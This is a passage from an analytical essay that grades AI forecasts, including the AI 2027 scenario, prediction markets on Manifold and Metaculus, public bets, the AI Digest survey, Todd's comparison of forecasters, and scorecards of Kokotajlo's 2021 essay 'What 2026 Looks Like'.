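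Lifland also pointed out that Newman's 80% figure for revenue was actually the average for revenue and valuation. He thought valuation had since caught up with the story's $1 trillion for April 2026. A reader objected that OpenAI's official valuation was only $852 billion. Lifland was relying on secondary markets, where investors were trading existing shares at prices that valued both OpenAI and Anthropic at slightly above $1 trillion. In February the authors had used official valuations, so part of the improvement came from changing the source.

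Newman's broader point still holds without the 17% figure, and Lifland agreed that the lower estimate of uplift in early 2025 was a relevant change of mind.

### Dated predictions from a sceptic

Lunt (2025), in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, called the scenario "way off" and registered a long list of predictions for the end of 2027, partly in order to be able to gloat about them at Christmas that year. Many simply deny events in AI 2027. AI will not have automated AI research or be improving itself in any meaningful way, Chinese spies will not have stolen a model, and no president will have seriously discussed nationalising AI. Others are independent of the story:

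- AI will improve Lunt's own productivity as a programmer by less than 25%.
- People will broadly acknowledge that language models are reaching a plateau.
- AI still won't write clever prose, tell novel funny jokes or make important scientific breakthroughs, except by accident.
- Models will still reason in text, whereas AI 2027 has them switch in March 2027 to "neuralese", internal signals that people can't read.
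- The market for AI companions will at least double.

Lunt's main reason for expecting slower progress is the view that language models are good only at shallow thinking, which includes recall and step-by-step logic, and not at deep thinking, in which the unconscious mind makes useful new connections. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it can take only a limited number of steps before producing each word, and according to Lunt it then loses everything except the words written so far.

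This last claim is too strong. A model of this type can still look up many of the intermediate results it computed for earlier words, though it can't feed a late layer's result back into an early layer without writing something down. A commenter also pointed out that the brain may be no deeper, because people react consciously in about 200 milliseconds and a neuron takes about one millisecond to influence its neighbours, so the brain can take at most 200 steps in a row.

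Lunt's criticism of the authors' method is stronger. For the step from a Superhuman Coder to a Superhuman AI Researcher, the authors gave four possibilities, with durations at human speed of zero, two, five and five years and probabilities of 15%, 25%, 30% and 30%:

$$0.15 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 2 + 0.30 \times 5 + 0.30 \times 5 = 3.5 \text{ years}$$

They then shortened this to 0.3 years because AI would be doing the work. Lunt mentions a fivefold speed-up, which would give 0.7 years, but the lower figure makes sense if the speed-up grows during the step towards the next milestone's 25x. Lunt objected that the probabilities were guesses, suspiciously close to 25% each, and that the supporting text gave little more than intuition for them. That is largely true, and 193 pages of supporting research can make such guesses look firmer than they are. But it doesn't show that the step will be slow,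 since tripling every duration would still leave it at about a year.

Lunt's list is hard to grade in places because it gives no probabilities and some items, such as "nothing particularly scary happens", have no clear resolution criteria. The productivity prediction depends on what Lunt believes at the end of 2027. A few predictions already look doubtful a year before the deadline. The claim that AI won't be "meaningfully" improving itself is hard to square with METR's November estimate for Anthropic, unless "meaningfully" is read as a very high bar. In security research, Mythos Preview was deliberately searching for flaws, not working "by accident", when it found one in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

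Lifland, who had only skimmed the post, replied that he agreed with most of its predictions in his median case, since AI 2027 had been roughly his 80th percentile for how fast things might go. Another of the scenario's authors wrote that the whole team expected timelines longer than 2027, and asked Lunt for a median date. So if 2027 passes without a takeoff, Lunt's forecast will have been more accurate than the scenario, but only slightly more accurate than its authors' own forecasts. For example, a sceptic who had given a 95% chance to 2027 passing without a takeoff would have done only slightly better than someone who had given it 80%.

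The predictions Lifland considered less likely than not are more useful for distinguishing the two. He thought AI might already have written novel, funny jokes, and he was unsure about clever prose because it depended on the definition. He accepted the rest of that item, including the absence of important scientific breakthroughs. He also disagreed, without much confidence, that people would broadly acknowledge a plateau. That prediction is easier to check than the one about jokes, and by October 2026 the evidence was mostly against it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a range of forecasts with the previous 18 months and found that almost everyone except the leaders of AI companies had underestimated the pace of progress.

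## Prediction markets, surveys and comparisons of forecasters

Lunt attached no probabilities to the predictions for 2027, and AI 2027 attaches none to most of its events. Prediction markets can supply some. On Manifold, users write questions and trade shares in the answers with a play currency called mana (Ṁ). A "yes" share pays Ṁ1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of Ṁ0.70 means traders put the chance at roughly 70%. Metaculus users enter probabilities or dates instead of trading, and the site combines them into one forecast.

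A prediction market question can grade AI 2027 only after it resolves. Until then, its price is just another forecast. If traders give one of the scenario's claims a 9% chance, they disagree with it, but they may be wrong. Few of the questions people have based on AI 2027 have resolved, and most have deadlines between the end of 2026 and 2030.

### Five claims on Manifold

The broadest of these markets is Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* (2025). Its creator left out claims that outsiders can't check, such as whether OpenAI has a secret Agent-1. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the number of traders grew from 44 to 61, and total trading rose from about Ṁ3,100 to Ṁ5,600.

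| Claim | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The leading US AI company has revenue of $45 billion in 2026 | 70% | 70% |
| The mainstream view of AI shifts to "guess this is the next big thing" | 67% | 62% |
| AIs can do everything that a computer science degree teaches | 45% | 48% |
| A company releases a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2025 | 57% | 28% |
| China's Communist Party nationalises AI research | 13% | 9% |

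The low price on nationalisation fits the authors' view in August that this part of the story was more of a miss. The other prices are harder to interpret, partly because the creator settled some of the rules after trading had begun. When a trader asked why the claim about computer science degrees wasn't already true, the creator said it would count only if there was an established consensus that AI could fully replace a junior software engineer. A model could pass every exam in the degree and still not meet that standard, so the 48% is a forecast of a stricter claim than the one in AI 2027.

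The definition of revenue could reverse the result. In October 2025 the creator reread the scenario, consulted three chatbots, and decided that $45 billion meant total revenue from January to December, not the annualised rate at the end of the year. Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $65 billion by September 2026, according to Todd, so the claim has come true on the annualised reading. But if Anthropic's rate was $9 billion at the start of January and grew by a steady percentage each month to $65 billion at the end of September, the company would have taken in only about $21 billion over those nine months. Its total for the year would be about $37 billion if growth then stopped and $44 billion if it continued at the same speed, both short of $45 billion. OpenAI started the year with more revenue and might have the larger total, which would also raise the question of which company is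 leading.

The compute option stayed open after its deadline. In December 2025 the creator asked traders for evidence on whether a public model had used 10²⁷ FLOP, and three months later the option was trading at 28%. By then the event had either happened or not, so traders were betting on what evidence would turn up and how the creator would interpret it. AI Futures Project's best guess was that no leading company had trained anything substantially larger than GPT-4.5, which suggests "no". But nobody outside the companies can be sure, so a creator who has to pick an answer may be guessing.

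### A market that did resolve

A question on Manifold (2025) about the scenario's claims for 2025 has resolved. It required at least two of three milestones by the end of that year:

- Companies offer AI agents as personal assistants that can handle tasks with several steps, or specialised agents work on their own inside companies.
- At least two major providers charge more than $100 a month for their top agents.
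- A leading company is building datacentres to train models with more than ten times the compute of GPT-4.

The creator judged that all three milestones had been met and resolved the question as "yes". The main evidence for the first was OpenAI's Operator agent, released in January 2025. The main evidence for the third was the Stargate datacentre project, which President Trump and several companies announced the same month. Two milestones were enough for a "yes", so the question was arguably settled before AI 2027 appeared in April. Its descriptions were accurate, but someone who had read the news in January could have written them.

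### What thin trading does

In a market with few traders, one person can move the price a long way. Manifold's *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans* (2025) is about coding ability by January 2027. It stood at 32% in July 2025 with 35 traders. A trader once moved the price from 39% to 45% by spending Ṁ10 on "yes", which is 1% of the Ṁ1,000 Manifold gives every new user.

Another market, Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"* (2025), is about whether, by the end of 2030, a leading model with millions of users will reason in a form that people can't follow. Its price fell from 86% in November 2025 to 70% in February 2026. In that time only two traders joined, and total volume rose by roughly Ṁ240. With so little trading, the 16-point fall may only mean that one or two people changed their minds or sold to get their mana back.

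Thin trading does less harm to a market's resolution, because the number of traders doesn't affect what happened, but there is a risk that fewer people check the wording. The coding market's creator originally promised to resolve it "yes" if nobody could demonstrate an economically valuable coding task that a person could do and an AI could not. Nine days after AI 2027 came out, the creator added that AI must be able to replace any human developer in all technical work, including designing and monitoring systems but excluding AI research. A trader agreed with the change but pointed out that the original criteria had implied something different.

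The rule also matches the scenario poorly. AI 2027's Superhuman Coder arrives in March 2027, but the market's creator took January from a chart of AI abilities on the website. A single task that humans still do better would be enough for a "no". The market could therefore resolve "no" in February 2027 even if AI 2027 is nearly right about coding.

One trader bought "no" there because "yes" would mean that everyone was doomed. The reasoning is a joke, but it points to a real bias in markets on dangerous AI. Suppose a trader thinks an event has a 40% chance and expects winnings to be worth only half as much if it happens. The highest price at which buying "yes" makes sense is then

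$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.5}{0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6} = 0.25$$

If many traders had this attitude, the price would stay well below the probability they believe is right. The effect is probably small with play money, since people trade largely for reputation and fun.

Manifold's *2025 SOTA LLM releases cause Kokotajlo to increase AGI timeline estimate?* (2025) resolves on what Kokotajlo says in public, and is one of the questions inspired by AI 2027 that aren't about AI progress. In November 2025, replying to news of a new OpenAI coding model, he wrote that the team's timelines had become "a bit longer still". A trader thought this met the criteria, but the market's creator wanted to wait until the end of the year in case Kokotajlo changed his mind, and had reserved the right to cancel the market if Kokotajlo's comments conflicted. The question is a very indirect measure of the scenario's accuracy,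 and Kokotajlo's median estimate moved earlier again a few months later.

### Metaculus

In June 2025 ChristianWilliams (2025), in *Forecast AI 2027*, announced a series of questions on Metaculus about the scenario's milestones, which the site's staff wrote with input from its authors. Metaculus listed 16 of them in July 2026. They attracted more forecasters than the Manifold markets did traders, at least on political questions:

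- Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) has a deadline of the end of 2028. In October 2025, 82 forecasters put the chance at 20%.
- Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) concerns the deployment of frontier AI before 2028. In August 2025, 72 forecasters gave it 10%.
- Metaculus' *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025) had 49 forecasters in November 2025 and an estimate of 1 December 2027.
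- Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025) is about RE-Bench, the research engineering test. In August 2025 its 13 forecasters had a median of 31 March 2027, and half of their combined probability lay between September 2026 and October 2027.

AI 2027 has neuralese arriving in March 2027, 23 months after publication. The Metaculus estimate is 32 months after publication, or 0.72 times the scenario's pace, which is close to the authors' own grades. The similarity is partly coincidence, because the scenario's model is still internal when it starts using neuralese, while the Metaculus question requires a public release.

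One resolved question is weak evidence of who forecasts better. A few dozen would be more informative, provided they don't all depend on whether AI research speeds up sharply.

### Bets and bounties

Kokotajlo and colleagues ran into the same problem when they invited sceptics of AI 2027 to bet against them. In their spring 2025 post, *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, they wrote that most of the offers depended on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. They had confirmed two bets by then.

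Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI wouldn't reach the Superhuman Coder milestone by the end of 2028, with the software executive Guillermo Rauch as judge. Even odds favour AI 2027's side if the milestone has more than a 50% chance of arriving by then. Those odds were good for that side by Kokotajlo's forecast, which had a median of 2028 for human-level AI, but bad by Lifland's, which had a median of 2030 for the milestone itself.

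Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet that AI 2027 would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's earlier *What 2026 Looks Like*. If the new scenario is at least as accurate as of April 2028, the authors receive $800, and otherwise Kulveit receives $100. The authors therefore come out ahead on average if AI 2027's chance of matching the older post is above

$$\frac{100}{100 + 800} \approx 11\%$$

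The post's writer called the odds "criminal" and complained that the team was practically giving money away to Kulveit. On the published terms, that is true only if the team's chance of winning is below 11%. This would imply a very low opinion of the new scenario or a very high one of the old. The writer may have been joking, or may have confused which side the odds favoured.

Kulveit's bet is one of the few wagers on AI 2027's overall accuracy. It has no published formula for comparing two long stories. Judges drawn from Mowshowitz, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, the AI researcher Daniel Eth and the three best AI models of the day will decide the outcome. They could reasonably disagree about whether to give AI 2027 credit for making more specific claims, or for describing a period when AI was changing faster.

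The authors wanted bets that weren't all about the same event, so they asked for conditional ones, such as bets on what would happen if there was an intelligence explosion. Conditional questions often end without a result. On Metaculus, 12 forecasters estimated when AI would be capable of developing AI software. Their estimate was July 2028 if the US restricted compute before 2026, and April 2027 if it didn't. The US didn't restrict compute in that way, so Metaculus annulled the first forecast, and its accuracy can't be measured.

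The AI Futures Project also offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing its mind about a forecast enough to have substantially altered the scenario, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. These bounties reward criticism that could improve its later forecasts, but they don't grade this one. The $2,500 bounty could have paid for the slower scenario that the forum reviewer wished for in October 2025.

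### The AI Digest survey

For its 2025 survey, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected probabilities and numerical forecasts from 421 people about where AI would stand at the end of that year. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

Respondents came mostly through AI Digest's posts on X and its newsletter, and they weren't typical of the public or of AI researchers. About 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something like human extinction. The group also included well-known forecasters such as Cotra, who came third, and Wildeford, who came fourteenth.

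| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
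| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which respondents overestimated progress, as AI 2027 had. The score rose by 9.2 points instead of the forecast 16.3, or 0.56 times as fast. Epoch AI found that models had between them solved 87% of the problems, but no single model could solve all of those reliably.

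The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right because two errors offset each other. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement had a median about 30% below the final outcome, and those made after it had a median about 10% too high. The accuracy of the overall median therefore doesn't show that either group of forecasters understood how quickly AI would improve at mathematics.

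Two of the outcomes also depend on how the tests were run. The RE-Bench score comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and stronger, untested models might have scored higher. Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld score as 66.3% and corrected it to 72.6% after publication, which raised the forecast's error from six points to nearly thirteen. OSWorld's makers had also changed most of its tasks in July, so respondents in effect predicted scores on a different test.

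### Revenue, risk and public attention

Respondents expected annualised revenue of $16 billion and the real figure was almost twice that. Part of the error came from the survey itself, since the starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue for August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached about $6.4 billion. If respondents had expected the same percentage growth from the later figure, they would have forecast

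$$\frac{16}{4.7} \times 6.4 \approx \$22 \text{ billion}$$

That would have removed about 40% of the gap. The rest is a real forecasting error, because revenue grew by about 4.8 times in a year. This unusually worried group expected much less commercial success than there was, which is some evidence against the view that people worried about AI exaggerate its progress.

The risk questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to judge anyone on. OpenAI dropped its fourth category, persuasion, without having raised that rating. The questions resolved on OpenAI's decisions, so respondents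 had to predict how cautious the company would be as well as what its models could do. On Cybench, some respondents guessed that companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores, which helps explain why their forecasts were 20 points too low.

Public attention to AI rose much less than the forecasters expected. AI 2027 made a similar mistake, although its numbers were modest. In a 2025 post, Kokotajlo and colleagues defended a forecast that only 4% of people would name AI as the most important problem in Gallup's poll in 2027, noting that even climate change had recently got just 1%. The survey's figure for the end of 2025 was 0.625%, which would have to rise more than sixfold to reach 4%.

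Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. An average of 81% of these ranges contained the answer on the five benchmarks, compared with 58% for revenue. Respondents seem to have judged their uncertainty about the benchmarks well, but they were overconfident about revenue.

### Short and long timelines

Survey respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were not clearly better or worse at forecasting AI benchmark scores than those who expected them later. They generally predicted higher scores, and their average accuracy on the benchmark questions was −0.014, against +0.059 for the others (higher is better). Individual accuracy scores ran from about −6 to 2, and a difference this small could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

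The results give neither group much reason to change its mind. According to Epoch AI, many people with long timelines also expect benchmark scores to rise quickly, but doubt that high scores mean AI can do real jobs. This is the main disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who expects human-level AI to take decades. A year of benchmark results can't settle it. The revenue result is more direct evidence, but it went against both sides' expectations.

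The 2026 round should be somewhat better at separating sceptics from forecasters who expect AI to speed up research a lot. The AI Futures Project's January 2026 invitation listed uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up research, alongside benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion. Uplift is close to the centre of the disagreement, because a sceptic can expect high benchmark scores but not a large speed-up. It is also hard to measure, so the organisers may have trouble determining the outcome.

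### Was almost everyone too slow?

Todd reached a stronger conclusion in October 2026 after comparing 18 months of progress with forecasts by superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events), AI researchers, company leaders and himself. He judged that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had also underestimated it but by less, and that company leaders had generally expected slightly too much.

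Todd used more than one scoring method. For numerical questions, he mostly compared forecasts with the latest results. For his own numerical forecasts, he also checked whether the answer fell inside the range he had given. Many of the numbers come from LEAP, a panel in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Todd joined it in August 2025.

| Measure | Others' forecast | Todd's forecast | What happened |
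|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mostly below Todd's | 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Below Todd's | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 | 6 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by end of 2025 | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at end of 2025 |
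| Annualised AI company revenue | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $225 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The revenue forecasts aren't quite comparable, since the superforecasters' figure covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, while Todd's covers all frontier companies. Todd's forecast may turn out too high, though the actual figure would still fall within his range. By his count, three of his five forecasts fell inside their ranges, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

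Todd gives two explanations for his own errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also hadn't appreciated that a benchmark score rising from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as one rising from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a gain of two points and expects two more will forecast far too low if the score is doubling.

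The largest misses were in mathematics. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median estimate for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a bigger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that require a new idea.

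These are big errors, and in the same direction, so Todd is probably right about the groups he studied, but "almost everyone" is too broad. The AI Digest respondents made their FrontierMath forecasts around the beginning of 2025, at least half a year before Todd, and their median of 40% for December 2025 was almost exactly right. Their forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Most forecasters were also right that AI wouldn't have large effects on GDP or employment by now, as Todd acknowledges.

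Todd writes that anyone who expected company leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well. This is a generous verdict, because taking 18 months instead of six means progress is one-third as fast as predicted, which is much worse than any overall grade AI 2027 has received from its authors. Todd counts AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts, based on its authors' estimate that progress has been 70–90% as fast as predicted. He notes that its revenue forecast was too low, at $38 billion a year for the leading company in September 2026.

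### The loudest predictions

Three company leaders come out badly in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that records what it calls the "loudest" public predictions about AI. On 15 August 2026 it listed 12, of which five had settled. Four were misses:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years.
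- Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The only hit was the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The Ledger credits it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who had bet on it against his colleague Paul Christiano. The bet shows only that Yudkowsky thought a gold medal more likely than Christiano did, not that he expected one.

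A hit rate of one in five contradicts Todd less than it seems to, because Todd allows company leaders up to three times as long as they said. By that standard, a prediction made in January 2025 for the end of the year has until the end of 2027 to come true, while the Ledger counts it as a miss on 1 January 2026. Both standards are sensible, since people who planned their careers or budgets around the stated date needed it to be right, while those who wanted to know roughly where AI was heading could accept a delay.

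The Ledger states a rule for each claim, links to dated evidence and has two AI models check the verdict independently. These checks don't protect it from choosing the wrong rule, because both models apply the same rule to the same evidence. Hinton predicted that AI would do better than radiologists, and added that medical schools should stop training them. The Ledger counts the prediction as correct only if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, and its main evidence against it is that the number of radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth is a good reason to reject his advice, but the number of radiologists can grow even if AI reads scans better than they do.

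The forum post *2025 in AI predictions* has a similar slant. For example, it marks as false a social media user's forecast that a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of 2025. The best score it cites is 37.2%. Anyone who read only this post and the Ledger would think that AI had fallen short of nearly everyone's forecasts.

### A long record with the same grader

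The annual State of AI Report (2026) is a better source for a hit rate, because each edition makes about ten predictions for the next 12 months and the following edition grades all of them. Its authors can't drop failed predictions later, though they do choose what to predict and grade the results themselves. They counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025.

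How well they did depends on what a partial hit is worth, especially for the latest year:

| A partial hit counts as | All 69 predictions | The 10 from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A miss | 48% | 20% |
| Half a hit | 57% | 45% |
| A hit | 67% | 70% |

2025 was the authors' worst year on the strict count and slightly better than average on the generous one. They give a partial mark when a prediction got the trend right but the size or the company wrong, or when a number came close to a threshold without crossing it. AI 2027's revenue and benchmark claims would receive many partial marks.

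The forecasters object to comparing their record with a coin flip, because many of their predictions were about unusual events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing. The objection is reasonable, since a 48% success rate is excellent for events that had a 20% chance and poor for events that had a 70% chance. But they didn't record the probabilities, so nobody can now tell how good their 48% was.

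They say most of their misses were errors of timing. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model. They marked this as a miss a year later, and it then happened. The maintainer of the AI 2027 Tracker would apparently have moved that prediction to "confirmed". In an analysis of the predictions up to 2024, they scored 75% on what companies would do, but only 38% on geopolitics and 38% on investment. If AI 2027 has the same weakness, a good grade for benchmarks and revenue is little evidence that it is right about China and the US government.

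### How the choice of forecasts decides the verdict

A survey and a list of famous predictions can lead to opposite conclusions about forecasters, even when both are graded correctly, because they include different forecasts. In a hypothetical case, five people predict that AI will reach some milestone in 2025, 2027, 2030, 2033 and 2040, and it arrives in 2028. A survey of all five would show that people underestimated AI, since the median forecast was 2030, two years too late. A list of famous predictions would include the 2025 forecast, which got the most attention because it was the most dramatic, and count it as another failure of AI hype.

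Deadlines make the difference larger. The Ledger can settle a claim that something will happen by 2025 once 2025 ends. It also lists the view of Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, that human-level AI is about a decade away, which is still pending. If progress is slow, bold predictions will fail years before cautious ones can be confirmed, so the settled claims will include too many failed bold predictions.

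Todd's comparison has the opposite bias, because grading a rising number before its deadline can show that a forecast was too low but not that it was too high. His FrontierMath forecast was for the end of 2026, and he could call it too low as soon as the score passed 32%. His revenue forecast couldn't be proved too high until the year was over, so he could say only that it "might" be overoptimistic. This bias can't explain errors as large as those on FrontierMath, where the score passed his 2026 figure a year early, but it probably makes the forecasts look more consistently too low than they will when the deadlines have passed.

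The best way to compare forecasters is to have them all answer the same questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the Metaculus Cup, in which leading human forecasters and AI systems compete on about fifty shared questions. An AI came third in a recent round. LEAP and the AI Digest survey also give their participants the same questions, so differences in accuracy within each survey can't be due to some participants having harder questions. The Ledger's 20% and the State of AI Report's 48% can't be compared this way because they are based on different sets of questions.

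## Scorecards of What 2026 Looks Like and Situational Awareness

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The dates for nearly all its predictions have now passed, so it is the closest thing to a finished test of the method he later used for AI 2027. *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, came out in June 2024. Its most dramatic claims, like AI 2027's, concern 2027 and after.

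### The 2021 story

Kokotajlo predicted the years 2022 to 2026 in order, assuming each time that his earlier predictions had come true. In his account of 2022, the big companies have models trained on images as well as text, and their chatbots are fun but shallow. In 2023 the hype is "insane", and the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train but earn that back within about a year. In 2024 companies stop training bigger models, the hype fades, the United States and China fight over chips, and political campaigns use AI to write propaganda. In 2025 AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as human experts. Researchers also get better answers by letting models run longer in "bureaucracies", in which several AI components pass work to one another. By 2026 AI assistants finally work, hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly, the internet has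 split into ideological territories, and the world economy is growing no faster than before.

He expected the real world to diverge quickly from this. He wrote that anyone who wanted to hold the errors against him should produce an equally detailed story of their own from 2021.

### Nineteen claims right out of 35

In February 2025 a forum reader graded the chapters for 2022 to 2024 claim by claim in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025):

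| Year | Right | Mixed or unclear | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The post's bottom row has eight mixed and six wrong, which doesn't match the yearly figures. The reviewer changed several scores after showing a draft to Lifland, so the numbers may come from different versions. The difference is too small to affect the result. One would expect the decline from year to year, because each chapter of the story assumes that the previous one came true.

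The reviewer also rated each claim's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on), and multiplied this by a correctness score from 0 to 2. The average correctness was 1.43 and the average product was 3.37. Dividing one by the other gives the average difficulty of the claims that earned the points:

$$\frac{3.37}{1.43} \approx 2.4$$

On this scale, 2 means expert consensus and 3 means speculative but on trend. Every claim the reviewer marked wrong had a difficulty of at least 3, so Kokotajlo did best on the easier claims. The reviewer compared Kokotajlo's scores with Isaac Asimov's, which the research group Arb had graded on the same scale. Asimov's averages were 0.82 and 2.50, which gives a difficulty of about 3.0. Asimov was right much less often than Kokotajlo, but he was predicting 36 years ahead on average, and the claims he got right were harder.

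These scores are rough. The reviewer spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition. OpenAI's o3-mini model graded some of the same claims and differed from the reviewer by an average of 0.75 points on the two-point correctness scale, though it had no web search and had a knowledge cutoff of October 2023.

People also disagreed about individual predictions. The reviewer considered the prediction that hype would fade in 2024 one of the worst, while a commenter thought it was completely right. The reviewer counted "We don't see anything substantially bigger", also about 2024, among the three most impressive predictions. A year later, Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, called it a miss because companies had trained some bigger models, and Kokotajlo agreed with her.

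Another of the three most impressive claims was that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. As evidence, the reviewer first cited a model trained with a fourteenth of that compute, then replaced it with Grok-2, at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, after a reader suggested it. The verdict was reasonable, but the reviewer had reached it before finding supporting evidence. A commenter on the forum awful.systems called the grading overall very generous but didn't discuss individual claims.

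### Propaganda and the other misses

"What 2026 Looks Like" was most wrong about propaganda. It describes a 2026 in which the Mormons have built a "Christian Coalition" internet with its own email, social network and payment processor, and most people stay inside an online territory run by the Western left, the Western right, China's Communist Party or Putin. When Collier went through the essay with Kokotajlo in 2026, Kokotajlo said he had "basically missed this". One reason he gave was that in 2021 many technology companies seemed to be openly on the left and steering public debate through moderation. He had expected them to continue with better tools, but many stopped, and some switched sides.

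Kokotajlo added that AI propaganda might be as common as he had predicted without anybody noticing, since the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. That is possible, but he also predicted separate internets with their own payment processors, which would be easy to see and don't exist. The story also has Kamala Harris winning the 2024 election. She became the candidate, which was a good guess in 2021, but she lost.

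Kokotajlo also wrongly expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 as new factories opened. The 2025 reviewer found seven that had opened since 2022. Three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, but none could make the most advanced ones. Collier suggested that people who expect fast AI progress tend to underestimate how long physical work takes. Kokotajlo called this a myth and pointed out that he had been too cautious about adoption, since billions of people already use chatbots. But this doesn't answer her, because people can start using a chatbot without building anything. Better evidence for him is that the compute predictions were among the most accurate in AI 2027's own first scorecard.

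Some of Kokotajlo's predictions came true in a different way than he described. He expected companies to create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, and to sell assistants that could play video games with their users. Agents arrived in 2025, but companies had trained them on mathematics, coding and web research. Kokotajlo told Collier that he should have thought more about the business side, because processing video is expensive and few customers would pay extra for a companion in Minecraft. Meta's Cicero program played Diplomacy well in 2022, three years earlier than he predicted, although he recalled that it matched people only when they didn't know it was an AI.

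These differences matter more to readers who use the story to understand why things happen, which is one of the main reasons to write scenarios. Readers who care only about what happens can ignore them.

### How far the record supports AI 2027

Alexander began his Astral Codex Ten introduction to AI 2027 with the 2021 essay and wrote, "He got it all right." He immediately qualified this, noting that the United States had restricted chip exports in 2022 rather than 2024, that AI had mastered Diplomacy earlier than predicted, and that the predicted propaganda had not appeared. He also disclosed that he had worked on AI 2027 and said the team did not expect to be as lucky again. AI 2027's summary, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed the scenario.

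Nineteen of the 35 claims were right and many of the others were partly right, so calling them "all right" is too strong. But 54% is a very good result for a story, since Kokotajlo made most of the claims specific.

One reason for caution is selection. Suppose 50 people had written such stories in 2021, and each had a 5% chance of doing this well by luck. The chance that at least one of them would succeed is

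$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$$

and that is the one people would remember. In practice this probably explains only a little of Kokotajlo's success. Very few people wrote anything as detailed, and OpenAI hired him about a year later, before most of his predictions had come due.

The claims also aren't independent of each other. Someone who believed in 2021 that language models would keep improving with scale could derive the chatbots, the investment, the chip dispute and the assistants from that one belief. The essay is therefore strong evidence that Kokotajlo was right about scaling, but much weaker evidence about his judgement on other subjects. The 2025 reviewer had the impression that his technical claims were more accurate than his social ones, and the State of AI Report's record shows a similar pattern.

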